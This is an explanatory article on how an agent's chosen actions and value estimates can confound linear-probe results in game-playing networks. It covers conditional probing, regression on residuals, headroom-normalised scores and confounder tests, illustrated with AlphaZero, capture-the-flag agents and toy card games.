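# Controlling for action and value confounds when probing learned representations in games

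## How an agent's actions and values can account for a probe's score

A probe is a simple statistical model that predicts a chosen fact from a neural network's internal activity. Researchers use probes to find out what game-playing networks represent about their games, such as whether a king is exposed in chess or which cards an opponent holds. They train the probe while keeping the network fixed. If the probe then predicts the fact well in positions outside its training data, they usually conclude that the network represents the fact.

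A network that plays a game has to choose a move and, in most designs, estimate the result. The choice and the estimate both depend on the state of the game, so both carry information about it. A probe for an exposed king may be picking up a poor evaluation, since an exposed king often leads to a loss, or a preference for some defensive move. A high score therefore doesn't show that the network holds any information about the king beyond its choice of move and its estimate of the result.

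### From observation to move

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail the network behind AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The network receives an observation, which is the current board and the seven before it, coded as 119 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Twenty blocks of computation follow, and each outputs 16,384 new numbers, called activations. Two small output modules then take the last block's activations as input. One computes the policy, a probability for every possible move, and the other computes the value, a single number that estimates the outcome of the game.

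For agents in general, a policy is the rule for choosing actions, and a value is the return (the total future reward) the agent can expect from a position or from a particular action in that position. Agents that see only part of the game at any moment often also have a recurrent state, a set of activations that carries over from one step to the next and serves as memory.

AlphaZero's two output modules compute the policy and the value from the last block's activations, so those activations must contain the information both modules need. A probe on those activations can therefore use information about the action and the value, whatever else the network represents.

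### Training a probe and scoring it

The researcher runs the network on a set of positions and stores the activations for each one with the correct value of the target, the fact being probed for. The game engine or a written rule supplies that value. A linear probe predicts the target as w · z + b, where z is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. For a yes-or-no target, a logistic function turns the sum into a probability. McGrath and colleagues fitted their probes for graded concepts, such as the mobility of the pieces, on 100,000 unique positions and tested them on 30,000 others. They also penalised large weights, because a probe with 16,384 weights can easily fit noise.

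Successive positions in one game resemble each other, so a random split puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, keeps each episode whole on one side of the split. For an agent that moves around a grid with a key and a door, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a stricter rule that puts every occurrence of a given task state on the same side.

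A probe's score also needs a baseline for comparison. The weakest is the majority baseline, which always guesses the most frequent answer, and beating it shows little about what an agent has learned. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) trained probes for variables such as the positions of balls and enemies in 22 games. On the features of trained agents, the probes reached a mean F1 of 0.27 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms), against 0.11 for the majority baseline. On the features of an untrained image-processing network with random weights, they reached 0.38. Anand and colleagues call the result preliminary, but the lesson holds up well enough without it, since a random network scrambles the screen but still passes on enough of it for a probe to use.

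A probe also needs an input baseline, which is a predictor given only the observation, the history of moves, or simple features of them. McGrath and colleagues trained the same kind of probe directly on the board as this baseline. They also ran a control task, in which the probe had to predict random numbers, to check how much it could fit on its own.

### What the capture-the-flag agent "knew"

An influential claim about an agent's knowledge is based on probe scores of this kind. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents at DeepMind to play capture the flag in Quake III Arena. A team scores when one of its players carries the opposing flag back to base while its own flag is safe there. If an opponent tags the carrier, the carrier drops the flag, which is then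 "stray" until somebody touches it. The agent received only the pixels on its screen and its game points, and chose among 540 combined actions fifteen times a second. After about 450,000 games, it had a higher win rate than strong human players.

Jaderberg and colleagues then wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent was carrying the flag, had recently seen its teammate, or was about to enter the opposing base. They asked each question about five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which made 200 features. For each feature, they fitted a logistic regression to the agent's recurrent state over 4.5 million game situations and tested it on held-out episodes. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" situation above a random "no" situation, so guessing gives 50%.

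The paper defines the agent as having knowledge of a feature if a linear probe can decode it "with sufficient accuracy", but doesn't give a threshold. Its 97% cut-off is for a separate search for single neurons that track a feature. The paper highlights the result for situations in which both flags are stray, where the probe scored 91% on the full agent and 70% on a simpler agent trained by self-play. The researchers also probed an untrained copy of the agent and tracked the scores during training.

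The untrained copy is a good control for the problem in the Atari games, because it would score as well as the trained agent if random weights were enough to preserve the information the probe needs. But it can't control for actions and values, because training gives the agent a skilled policy and a sensible value estimate along with any knowledge of the flags. The self-play agent can't control for them either, since it plays differently and so expects different returns. Jaderberg and colleagues describe no baseline given only the agent's action and value.

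Some of Jaderberg and colleagues' questions look more vulnerable to these confounds than others. Whether the agent will soon be in the opponent's base depends largely on where it is about to go, so a probe could score well by decoding the agent's next moves. The status of the flags affects the value, because the agent is rewarded for events such as picking up, returning and capturing a flag, and Jaderberg and colleagues found that the value estimate was sensitive to the sight of one. Whether the agent recently saw its teammate is probably less closely related to its actions or value, so a high score on that question would be more interesting.

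### A game with one hidden card

A toy game shows how large the effect can be. An opponent holds a card that is high or low with equal chance, and the agent can't see it. The agent may bet, which wins one unit against a low card and loses one against a high card, or fold, which costs nothing. Before the agent decides, the opponent either raises or checks. The opponent raises with 80% of high cards and 20% of low ones. The agent follows a simple rule and folds after a raise and bets after a check. Over 1,000 typical hands this happens:

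| | Card is low | Card is high |
|---|---|---|
| Agent bets | 400 | 100 |
| Agent folds | 100 | 400 |

Now suppose that the network's activations hold only a single number, 1 for "bet" and 0 for "fold". A probe for the opponent's card learns to answer "low" for 1 and "high" for 0. It is right in 800 of 1,000 hands, compared with 500 for the majority baseline, even though the network stores nothing about the card except its own decision. More test hands won't shrink that 30-point margin. A control task with scrambled labels won't reveal that the margin comes from the decision, because a probe on scrambled labels would score about 50%.

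The probe predicts "low" for all 500 hands in which the agent bets. Its 80% accuracy on these hands is the same as anyone would get by always guessing "low", and it cannot identify the 100 high cards.

*EVOKE* (2026) applies the same check to text games. It uses a classifier to predict what an action will change in the game from the action's words alone. Across all test cases, the classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each answer, so guessing gives 50%) reached 70.1% for the easiest of five outcomes. On cases where the same words had led to different outcomes within one game, it stayed between 46.6% and 52.6%.

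### Two further routes to a misleading score

In the card game, the probe's score comes from the chosen action, but it can come from the value instead. If p is the probability that the card is low, a bet has an expected return of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This is +0.6 after a check and −0.6 after a raise. A probe would also reach 80% on a network that stored only this expected return.

Controlling for the action does not necessarily control for the value, because either can be informative about the card when the other is not. Suppose a winning bet pays five units and a losing one still costs one. A bet is now worth 3.8 after a check and 0.2 after a raise, so the agent bets every time. Its action is then uninformative about the card, but a probe can still score 80% from its value estimate. Suppose instead that the agent has to name the card, and wins one unit if it is right and loses one if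 it is wrong. Its best guess is worth 0.6 whatever the opponent did, so the value is constant and only the action is informative about the card.

*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) reports a case of this second kind from the Discrete Cube task. A representation that preserved the optimal value could not distinguish goals with the same value, and success in the task correlated with how well a representation preserved the distinctions between actions. A baseline meant to rule out actions and values as explanations for a probe's score therefore has to include both.

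McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's value output in chess from sets of human concepts. Material, the count of pieces weighted by their worth, was the main predictor early in training, and king safety and mobility became important later. Because correlation runs in both directions, the value can also help a probe predict king safety.

The last way an agent can affect a probe's score is by influencing which positions end up in the data. On-policy data consist of positions reached by the agent's own play, while off-policy data come from another source, such as random play or human games. Suppose the card game has two opponents, one who raises exactly when the card is high and one who raises at random, and the agent can choose between them. If the agent always picks the first opponent, its action matches the card in every hand, and the probe on its one-number activations scores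 100%. If a coin flip picks the opponent instead, the same probe on the same network scores 75%, so the agent's preference for the first opponent accounts for the other 25 points.

Allchin studies agents that steer a small hidden machine from state to state. He notes that a probe's score on the agent's own play depends both on how well the network tracks the state and on how much the agent keeps the machine in a few states. He therefore adds a second probe on uniformly random play. McGrath and colleagues took their positions from a fixed archive of human games, partly so that changes in AlphaZero's policy during training could not change the mix of positions.

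Off-policy data don't rule out the other two routes, because the network computes a policy and a value for any position it receives, including one from a human game. Random play can also lead to positions unlike any in the network's training, where a low probe score may be due more to the unfamiliar positions than to the network's failure to learn the feature being probed.

### Four claims that a probe score might support

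People who report that a network "represents" some fact about a game may mean any of four things. Each meaning requires its own comparison, and the one-number network from the card game gets a different result on each.

| Claim | Evidence needed | One-number network |
|---|---|---|
| The target is decodable | The probe beats the majority baseline | Holds, 80% against 50% |
| It is decodable beyond the input baseline | The probe beats a predictor that sees only the observation, the history or simple features of them | Fails, since the opponent's raise alone gives 80% |
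| It is decodable beyond the action-and-value baseline | Activations improve on a predictor that sees only the action and the value | Fails, since the action alone gives 80% |
| The network uses it | A deliberate change to the activations changes behaviour as predicted | Appears to hold, since switching the number switches the bet |

McGrath and colleagues point out that a network can lose information about its input but can't create any. It can, however, put that information into a form that a simple probe can read, which is how a probe can beat an input baseline. How much such a result shows therefore depends on how sophisticated the baseline is. In *IRumAI* (2026), for example, a linear probe for the opponent's hidden cards in Indian rummy reached an AUC of 0.744, 3.4 points above a card-counting baseline that spreads probability evenly over all the cards whose location is unknown. Card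 counting ignores the agent's discard preferences and its estimate of how well it will do, so either could account for some of the 3.4 points.

AlphaZero's blocks copy the previous activations forward before adding anything new, so a probe deep in the network may also locate a pawn that has no bearing on the next move or the evaluation. The probe would easily outscore a prediction of the pawn's square from the action and value, but this would reveal little, because the square was already in the input.

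The comparison with action and value is the most important one for judging whether an agent models its game. Training directly shapes the policy and the value, and every competent agent has both in some form. If they explain a probe's score, the score shows only that the agent can play, which its results had already shown. A fact that the network represents separately from its current decision is more useful because it could inform other decisions. For example, a player that had registered "the card is probably high" could change its mind if the prize rose to five units, but one that had registered only "fold" could not. The residual gain is what the activations add to a baseline of action and value, and telling whether a small gain is more than noise requires a confidence interval.

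However, a residual gain of zero doesn't prove that the agent has no model. In the original card game, the value of a bet is 2p − 1, which is just a rescaling of p, the agent's belief about the card. Even if the network stored p exactly, it would add nothing to a baseline that included this value. No analysis of that game could separate the belief from the value, so the game has to change, for instance by varying the prize from hand to hand so that the same belief occurs with different values.

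A probe's score does not show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) describes language-model agents whose activations could be used to rank the available actions by value with a linear readout, but that ranking did not determine which action the agents took. Researchers usually test for use with interventions, but the one-number network shows that these can mislead too. Editing its activations along the probe's "high card" direction makes the agent fold, just as a belief in a high card would predict, but this happens because that direction is the decision to fold.

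## Measuring what activations add to the action and the value

Researchers compute the residual gain in several ways, and on the same data one method can give a negative number and another a large positive one. Here, T is the target, z is the network's activations in a position, and B is the baseline, which consists of the agent's action and value estimate in that position.

### Subtracting one score from the other

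The obvious method is to train one probe on the activations and another on the baseline, and subtract:

gain = score(z) − score(B)

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) explains a flaw in what it calls baselined probing, which subtracts a baseline's score from the representation's score. The paper studies language models, where a common probing target is a word's part of speech. Few words are ambiguous, so a baseline that sees only the word scores well. A representation that encodes the part of speech only for the ambiguous words scores worse than this baseline over the whole vocabulary. The subtraction therefore gives a negative result, even though the representation contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

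The same problem can arise in a game network. Suppose a layer marks an exposed king only in positions that the agent evaluates as comfortable. A probe on that layer misses the exposed kings in bad positions, where the low value would have indicated them, so it may well score lower than a probe on the value alone.

### Conditional probing

The remedy that Hewitt and colleagues propose is to give the baseline to both probes. For a game agent it works like this:

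1. Run the agent on a set of positions, store the target, the activations, the action and the value for each, and split the data by episode.
2. Train a probe on [B; 0], which is the baseline followed by a zero in place of every activation.
3. Train a probe of the same kind on [B; z], the baseline followed by the activations.
4. Score both on the same test positions and subtract.

gain = score([B; z]) − score([B; 0])

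The zeros only keep the two probes the same size, so any other constant would work, as would a probe trained on B alone. The comparison no longer penalizes the activations for lacking information that the action and value already provide.

Hewitt and colleagues tried both methods on ELMo, a language model with one layer that represents each word out of context and two that take the context into account. They measured scores in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. By subtraction, the first contextual layer was 0.20 bits better than the word-only layer at predicting the part of speech, and the second was 0.16 bits better. With conditional probing, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits. About half of the apparent decline between the two contextual layers came from the loss of information about the words themselves, which the word-only layer still had.

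The gain also depends on the kind of probe. Hewitt and colleagues define it relative to a chosen family, such as all linear probes:

gain = H(T | B) − H(T | B, z)

H is the lowest average log loss (a penalty for giving the true answer a low probability) that any probe in the family can reach with those inputs. Some of a linear probe's gain may come from easier access to information the baseline already has, so the gain may disappear with more powerful probes.

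Neuroscientists, who decode stimuli and traits from brain scans, have warned against including confounds among the predictors. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) argue in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* that this can't work, because a decoding study reports how well the whole model fits, and every useful predictor improves the fit, including the confounds. *Confounds in neuroimaging* calls the practice counterproductive for much the same reason. The objection is correct for the combined score by itself, but conditional probing avoids the problem by subtracting the baseline's score.

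When B is two numbers and z is 16,384, a probe trained on both can fit noise and score lower than a probe trained on B alone. A penalty on large weights may also shrink the weight on the value. One way around this is to fit the baseline first, then hold its prediction fixed while training a probe on the activations to correct it.

### The same feature with two different gains

Take a numerical score for king safety as the target. The agent's value correlates with it at 0.8 and a single feature of the activations correlates with it at 0.7. Squaring gives R², the share of the target's variance that a linear prediction explains, which is 0.64 for the value and 0.49 for the feature. What the two explain together depends on how strongly the feature and the value correlate with each other:

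R² = (r_TV² + r_TF² − 2 · r_TV · r_TF · r_FV) / (1 − r_FV²)

r_TV is the correlation between target and value, r_TF between target and feature, and r_FV between feature and value. When r_FV is 0.8, the sum is (0.64 + 0.49 − 0.896) / 0.36, or 0.65. When r_FV is 0.3, it is (0.64 + 0.49 − 0.336) / 0.91, or about 0.87.

| | r_FV = 0.8 | r_FV = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| R² of the feature alone | 0.49 | 0.49 |
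| R² of the value alone | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| R² of both together | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Feature's R² minus value's R² | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Conditional gain | 0.01 | 0.23 |

The feature's own score and the result of simple subtraction are the same in both columns. Only the conditional gain distinguishes a feature that nearly duplicates the value from one that adds a good deal of information that the value lacks.

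### Regressing out the action and the value

A researcher can also remove the action and value from the data before probing. This means fitting each activation as a linear function of the baseline and keeping only the residual, the part that the fit leaves over:

z̃ = z − Bβ

Applying the same step to the target gives T̃ = T − Bγ, where β and γ are the fitted weights. A probe then predicts T̃ from z̃. Because actions are categories, B contains a column of zeros and ones for each possible action, and the regression subtracts each action's average activation.

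In the king-safety example, the probe on residuals has an R² of 0.03 when feature and value correlate at 0.8, and 0.65 when they correlate at 0.3. These numbers are larger than the conditional gains of 0.01 and 0.23 because they are shares of only the variance that the value leaves unexplained. That variance is 0.36, and 0.23 is 65% of it. Snoek and colleagues remove confounds from the features only, which gives 0.01 and 0.23 again, the squared semipartial correlations. *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI*, which predicts traits such as fluid intelligence from brain connectivity, compares removing confounds from the features, the target or both. A published "R² after controlling for value" could be any of these, so a reader has to check which variables the researchers removed confounds from.

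### Why the regression has to stay inside the training fold

Many probing studies use cross-validation, in which the researcher splits the data into, say, ten folds, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until every fold has served as test data. Regressing out the value once, on all the data before the split, lets the test data influence that regression.

Snoek and colleagues predicted gender from brain scans of 217 people while controlling for brain size, which correlated with gender at about 0.6. When they used the whole dataset to regress brain size out of the scans, the predictions fell significantly below chance in every analysis of one type of scan and in some analyses of another. A classifier with no information should score at chance, so the procedure itself had to be at fault. When they fitted the regression separately within each training fold, the scores returned to a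 plausible level.

Regressing the value out of the activations on the whole dataset makes each activation's correlation with the value exactly zero across all positions. If the value closely tracks the target, this also pushes the activation's correlation with the target closer to zero than it would be by chance. Suppose that correlation reaches exactly zero, with 900 training positions and 100 test positions. If the activation and the target have a slight positive correlation in the training data by chance, their product (each measured from its mean) might average 0.01 there. The training products then add up to 9, so the test products must add up to −9, an average of −0.09 per position. The probe therefore learns a weak positive relation from the training data, although the relation in the test data is negative and stronger.

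In simulations by Snoek and colleagues, the bias grew with the number of features and with the correlation between confound and target. Probes of game networks are highly vulnerable to this bias because the networks have thousands of activations and their value often correlates with the target. The bias would make it look as though a network doesn't represent its game when it does.

The correct procedure learns β from the training folds and applies the same weights to the test fold:

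z̃_test = z_test − B_test · β_train

The target's weights γ also need to be estimated from the training data only. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* also applies this rule when standardising its confounds, using statistics computed from the training data.

Another way to control for a confound is to discard data until it no longer correlates with the target. Snoek and colleagues found that this errs in the opposite direction, making predictions look too accurate. In one analysis they dropped 46% of the participants, and predictions improved in many settings even though brain size, the confound, could no longer help. In a simulated dataset that they picked to show the effect clearly, the procedure removed the samples that were hard to classify. The classifier was wrong on 75% of the discarded samples and 20% of the remaining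 ones.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A gain of 0.05 is poor if the activations could have added 0.50 and excellent if they could have added 0.06. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to read every probe score against a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best R² that any predictor can reach from some restricted information O, and the ceiling is the best it can reach from the full information I:

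floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T | O) is the spread that remains in the target once O is known, and E averages it over positions. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

U = (score(z) − floor) / headroom

Garg mostly takes O to be a simple description of the input, such as the spelling of a place name. The same formulas work when O is the action and value, and the floor is then the score of the action-and-value baseline. O must not contain any information that is missing from I. This usually holds, because the network computes its policy and value from the observation. It fails if the agent samples its action at random and the target lies in the future, such as the agent's position one second later. The sampled action then affects the target but is not in the observation,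 so the ceiling has to include the action too.

Like simple subtraction, U penalises activations for lacking information that the baseline has. Garg therefore also gives a conditional version, which replaces score(z) with score([O; z]). In chess, the board determines any target defined by a rule on the board, so the ceiling is 1 and the headroom in the king-safety example is 0.36. U is −0.42 for both versions of the feature, while the conditional U is 0.03 and 0.65, matching the regression on residuals.

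Garg shows why it matters to divide the gain by the headroom, using small transformers that estimate an effect from the results of 32 simulated scientific studies. To weight the studies properly, a model has to infer how much the true effects vary between studies. The probe's target was the studies' combined precision, which depends on that hidden variation. The models recovered 95% of the headroom on both the original data and noisier data. The conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 on the noisier data, which on its own would suggest a representation about half as good, but the headroom had also fallen, from 0.62 to 0.33. Comparing a game agent's gain on its own play with its gain on random play is likely to raise the same problem, because the two sets of positions can differ in headroom.

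Headroom can vanish in two ways, and Garg gives an upper bound for each. Let Z be a hidden variable that the target depends on, such as the opponent's card, and let X be the evidence about Z that is in I but not in O.

With weak target sensitivity, the target hardly depends on Z. If T changes by at most L for each unit of change in Z, then

headroom ≤ E[L² · Var(Z | O)] / Var(T)

Suppose the target is whether the agent would win if both players showed their cards. When the agent holds a nearly unbeatable hand, the opponent's card makes almost no difference. The value already predicts the answer, so the activations can add almost nothing to the prediction.

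With weak identification, the target does depend on Z, but the evidence reveals little about it. If changing Z can move T by at most M, then

headroom ≤ M² · MI(X; Z | O) / (2 · Var(T))

where MI is the mutual information, the amount that X reveals about Z once O is known. An opponent who raises at random gives nothing away, so no predictor can tell a high card from a low one, and the ceiling has dropped to the floor. The original card game has no headroom either, because the agent's action already predicts the card as well as the opponent's raise does.

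When the headroom is small, the normalised score becomes erratic. Garg re-examined probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's activations. Predicting from the wording of the conversations alone gave accuracies between 92% and 98%, and gaps of a few points between the probe and this floor produced normalised scores from 0.27 down to −1.17. Garg sensibly compares the raw accuracies in such cases. Underestimating either the floor or the ceiling inflates U.

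### How much to put in the baseline

"Controlling for the action" can mean giving the baseline anything from a single move to a list of several thousand probabilities. A stronger baseline rules out more alternative explanations but leaves less room for the activations to improve on it.

| Baseline | What it captures | What can still produce a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen action | The move the agent makes | The agent's confidence in the move, and how good its position is |
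| Action probabilities | How the agent weighs the alternatives | How good its position is |
| Action probabilities and state value | The return it expects as well | Differences in expected return that don't affect the policy |
| Values of all actions | The return it expects from every option | Facts that change none of those returns |

The chosen action alone is a weak control. Suppose the opponent in the card game gives graded signals, after which the card is low with a probability of 95%, 65%, 35% or 5%, each equally often. The agent bets when a low card is more likely and folds otherwise. If the activations hold the exact probability, they predict the card with 80% accuracy, the same as the action, because the best guess is the same either way. But the remaining uncertainty about the card is 0.72 bits given the action and 0.61 bits given the probability, so the activations add 0.11 bits.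 This extra information is just what the agent expects to win by betting. The gain disappears once the baseline includes the value of a bet, so it isn't evidence of a separate belief about the card.

If an agent always picks the action with the highest value, the values of all actions determine both the chosen action and the state value. AlphaZero-style networks don't output these action values, but in a game with known rules, the researcher can approximate them by playing each move and evaluating the resulting position.

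The full policy vector can be too strong a control. If a chess program gives illegal moves a probability of zero, its policy shows which moves are legal, and the other probabilities, taken to several decimal places, hardly ever match those of another position. The vector therefore almost always identifies the position, and a powerful enough predictor could in principle work out the whole board from it, leaving the activations nothing to add. A linear probe can't do this, so it may still find a large gain from the activations. That gain shows that the target is easier for the probe to read from the activations than from the policy, but not that the activations contain information the policy lacks.

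A baseline can also be too weak because its predictor is too simple. Suppose the target is whether the game is close, meaning the value is near zero on a scale from −1 to 1. If wins and losses are equally common, a linear model of the value can't predict closeness, because both ends of the scale count as "not close". If the network has a unit for the distance between its value and zero, adding the activations will then produce a large gain that comes entirely from the value. Garg guards against this by fitting linear models, small neural networks and boosted decision trees to the same inputs and choosing among them on separate data.

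Many agents, including most language models, have no value output, so researchers must estimate the value, and error in the estimate inflates the gain. Suppose the agent's true internal value correlates with the target at 0.8, and the activations hold no other information about the target. Suppose also that the estimate correlates with the internal value at 0.9 and its error is random noise. The estimate then explains 0.52 of the target's variance and the activations explain 0.64, so the residual gain is 0.12 when it should be zero.

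Garg recommends choosing the baseline before looking at any probe scores, and reporting a nested series of baselines when no single one is obviously right. For a model fine-tuned on chemical data, the share of headroom recovered for one molecular property fell only from 0.71 to 0.69 as the baseline grew from a count of atoms to a detailed physical description. On the game of Othello, however, a richer baseline reversed the conclusion about one of Garg's probes. For game agents, a series that runs from the chosen action to the values of all actions would show at which point a gain disappears.

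### What a gain of zero leaves open

The network computes its action and value from the representation being probed, so controlling for them also removes some of the representation's own effects. Statisticians call this over-control. The more directly a fact shapes play, the better the baseline can predict it from the action and value alone, which leaves less for the activations to add. The method is therefore most likely to miss the facts an agent relies on most.

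The 0.8 correlation between the value and the king-safety feature that added 0.01 has at least two possible explanations. The feature may be a by-product of the evaluation with no particular connection to the king, or the network may use it to estimate king safety and base its evaluation largely on that estimate. The three correlations are the same in both cases, so no regression on these data can distinguish the two explanations.

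Headroom helps interpret a gain of zero. If there is no headroom, as when the value of a bet is just a rescaled belief about the card, the gain must be zero. If there is plenty, a gain of zero shows that the probe finds nothing about the target in the activations beyond what the action and value reveal. It doesn't prove that the target is absent. An agent might have a crude estimate of king safety and evaluate the tested positions by that estimate alone. Its value would mirror the estimate, so the gain would be zero even though the agent represents king safety, albeit crudely. The headroom would still be large, because the board determines king safety exactly.

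### A gain without the target in the activations

A gain can also appear when the activations contain no information about the target. Suppose an agent has to press a button to reach a treasure on its left or right. In half of the games the controls are reversed, so the left button moves the agent right.

| Treasure | Controls | Button pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Normal | Left |
| Left | Reversed | Right |
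| Right | Normal | Right |
| Right | Reversed | Left |

The action is S XOR W, where S is the side the treasure is on and W is whether the controls are reversed. Suppose the probed layer encodes only W, and S reaches the output by another route, such as a connection that bypasses the layer. The button alone predicts the treasure's side with 50% accuracy, because each button goes with each side equally often. The activations alone also give 50%. Together they give 100%, because the button and the state of the controls determine the side. Adding the activations to a conditional probe that can combine its inputs in this way therefore raises accuracy by 50 points, even though the layer contains no information about where the treasure is.

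A linear probe can't compute XOR, but it can recover a feature that the activations don't encode by combining them with the value. Suppose the agent's value is king safety plus material, the two are independent and vary equally, and the probed activations encode only material. The value explains half the variance in king safety and the activations explain none, but together they explain all of it, because subtracting material from the value leaves king safety. Regressing the value out of the activations doesn't help. Half the value is the best linear prediction of material, so the residual is half of material minus half of king safety. This residual correlates with king safety at −0.71 only because the regression introduced king safety into it. Snoek and colleagues mention this kind of suppressor effect as a reason why decoding can improve after a correction for confounds. It is a practical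 risk for chess probes because material is a large part of any chess evaluation.

The false gain arises only if the baseline contains something that the probed activations lack. The researcher can check this by trying to predict the action and value from the same activations. If a linear probe recovers both perfectly, adding them to the activations gives the probe no new information, and any gain must come from the activations. Perfect recovery is likely near the end of a network, where the activations feed directly into the outputs. It is much less likely in an early layer or from a handful of hand-picked features.

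Another check compares score([B; z]) with score(z). Garg divides the difference by the headroom and interprets the ratio as information about the target that the baseline contains and the representation has discarded. In Garg's transformers the ratio never exceeded 0.02, so adding the baseline to the activations barely helped. In the treasure game the difference would be 50 points. Readers can make this comparison themselves if a study reports scores for the baseline alone, the activations alone and both together.

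### What control tasks can and can't control

Control tasks, which replace the target with arbitrary labels, come in several forms, and each form tests for a different fault.

Shuffling the labels across positions breaks every link between the activations and the target. A probe with enough weights may still fit the shuffled labels in training, but it should score at chance on test data, and a higher score suggests an error in the procedure. A random label that stays the same whenever a position recurs is a harder test. If copies of a position fall on both sides of the split, the probe can recognise them and score well, so its score on the real target may also be partly due to memorisation. For conditional probing, the matching control replaces the zeros in [B; 0] with the activations from another, randomly chosen position. Both probes then have the same number of varying inputs, and the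 control shows how thousands of irrelevant inputs affect the score.

None of these controls addresses the confound with action and value, because arbitrary labels have no relation to how the agent plays. A probe that relied only on action and value would also show a large gap between the real task and the control task.

The researcher can preserve the target's relation to the action and value by drawing fake labels from the baseline's predictions. In the original card game, this means labelling the card "high" in a random 80% of the hands where the agent folds and 20% of those where it bets. A probe on the network that stores only its decision would score 80% on both the fake and the real labels, showing the researcher that the activations add nothing about the card beyond the decision. The method needs a baseline that gives accurate probabilities. If its predictions are too uncertain, the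 fake labels depend less on the action and value than the real target does, and the confound looks like information added by the activations.

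## Detecting a confound and deciding from a confidence interval

After measuring a residual gain, a researcher still has to check whether the probe relies on the action and the value, and whether the gain is larger than chance would produce. Several tests can reveal this reliance using only the stored activations, labels, actions and values. Each test can miss some cases, so it is better to run more than one.

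### Tests that reveal the confound

The quickest test for a confound is to predict the target from the action and value alone and compare the result with the probe's score. In the original card game both reach 80%, which is a clear sign of a possible confound. Matching scores don't prove that the probe uses the action, because different information can produce the same score. If the scores differ, a confound is still possible, because the predictor may be too simple or the value estimate too noisy.

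A stricter test holds the action and the value roughly constant. The researcher sorts the positions into groups that share an action and a narrow band of values, then compares the probe's accuracy in each group with that of always guessing the group's most common answer. Among the hands where the agent bets, the probe on the one-number network only matches this baseline, and its AUC is 50%.

Grouping positions into value bands controls for value only partly, however. Suppose the target is whether the agent's value is above zero, and the middle band runs from −0.2 to 0.2. A probe that reads the value can still classify every position in that band correctly. Narrower bands reduce this problem but soon leave too little data in each group. With 30 possible moves and ten bands, 2,000 positions are divided among 300 groups, an average of fewer than seven per group, and in many groups every position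 will have the same label. The positions in the groups that remain usable may be unusual.

Holding the action constant can also create a false result. In the treasure game, the probed layer encoded only whether the controls were reversed. But when the agent presses left, the treasure is always on the left if the controls are normal and on the right if they are reversed, so a probe trained on left presses predicts the treasure's side correctly every time.

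Training the probe on positions with one action and testing it on positions with another exposes this error. On right presses, normal controls mean the treasure is on the right, so the probe trained on left presses is always wrong. The one-number network also fails this test, because a probe trained only on bets receives a constant activation and always predicts "low", which is correct for only 20% of the folds.

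Accuracy can be misleading in this test because the share of high cards differs between bets and folds, so even a good probe may have its threshold in the wrong place. AUC avoids that problem, but the test still doesn't control for the value, which can carry over from one action to another as easily as the target can. A failure is also ambiguous, because a network might encode the same fact differently depending on its move.

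Another option is to shuffle the labels among positions with the same action and value band, retrain the probe on the shuffled labels, and repeat this a few hundred times. Shuffling preserves the target's relation to the action and value band but breaks its other links to the activations. If the real score is within the usual range of the shuffled scores, it is no evidence that the probe detects anything beyond action and value. Unlike drawing fake labels from a baseline's predictions, this method needs no probability model, but it has the same problems with wide bands and the treasure game.

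Shuffling also assumes that the labels within a group are interchangeable, but in games they usually aren't. An exposed king tends to stay exposed for several moves, and the activations also change gradually. Shuffling the labels of individual positions breaks up these runs, so the shuffled scores vary too little and an ordinary real score can look exceptional.

Finally, the researcher can check whether the probe makes the same mistakes as the baseline. The probe on the one-number network makes exactly the same 200 mistakes in 1,000 hands as a prediction from the action. But a probe can share the baseline's mistakes without access to the agent's action, because any predictor that uses an opponent's raise will be wrong when the opponent raises with a low card. Different mistakes don't prove that the probe has information beyond the action either, because random noise in how it reads the action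 would also produce them.

### Spisak's two confounder tests

Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, offers a way to control for the value without sorting it into bands. The method comes from research that predicts traits from brain scans. It works on a finished model and needs three things for each case: the true target y, the model's prediction ŷ and the confound c. It provides two tests, each with its own null hypothesis:

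| Test | Null hypothesis | Meaning of a small p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Partial confounder test | ŷ is independent of c, given y | The predictions follow the confound more closely than the target explains |
| Full confounder test | ŷ is independent of y, given c | The confound alone does not account for the predictions |

The partial test works like this:

1. Fit a smooth curve that predicts the confound from the target.
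2. Reorder the confound's values across cases many times, favouring orders that fit the curve. The confound keeps its relation to the target but loses any further relation to the predictions.
3. Compute R² between the predictions and the confound, for the real order and for each reordering.
4. Take the share of reorderings with an R² at least as high as the real one. This is the p-value.

The full test instead reorders the target while preserving its relationship to the confound. Spisak expects it to be less useful in practice, which makes sense in medicine, where any bias in a diagnosis is a defect. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* reports both tests and interprets a small p-value on the full test as evidence that the confound does not fully drive the model. For a game agent, whether the confound fully drives the model is closer to what the researcher wants to know.

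In the one-number network, the prediction is the action, so the partial test would detect a strong bias. The full test would detect none, because the prediction doesn't vary once the action is fixed.

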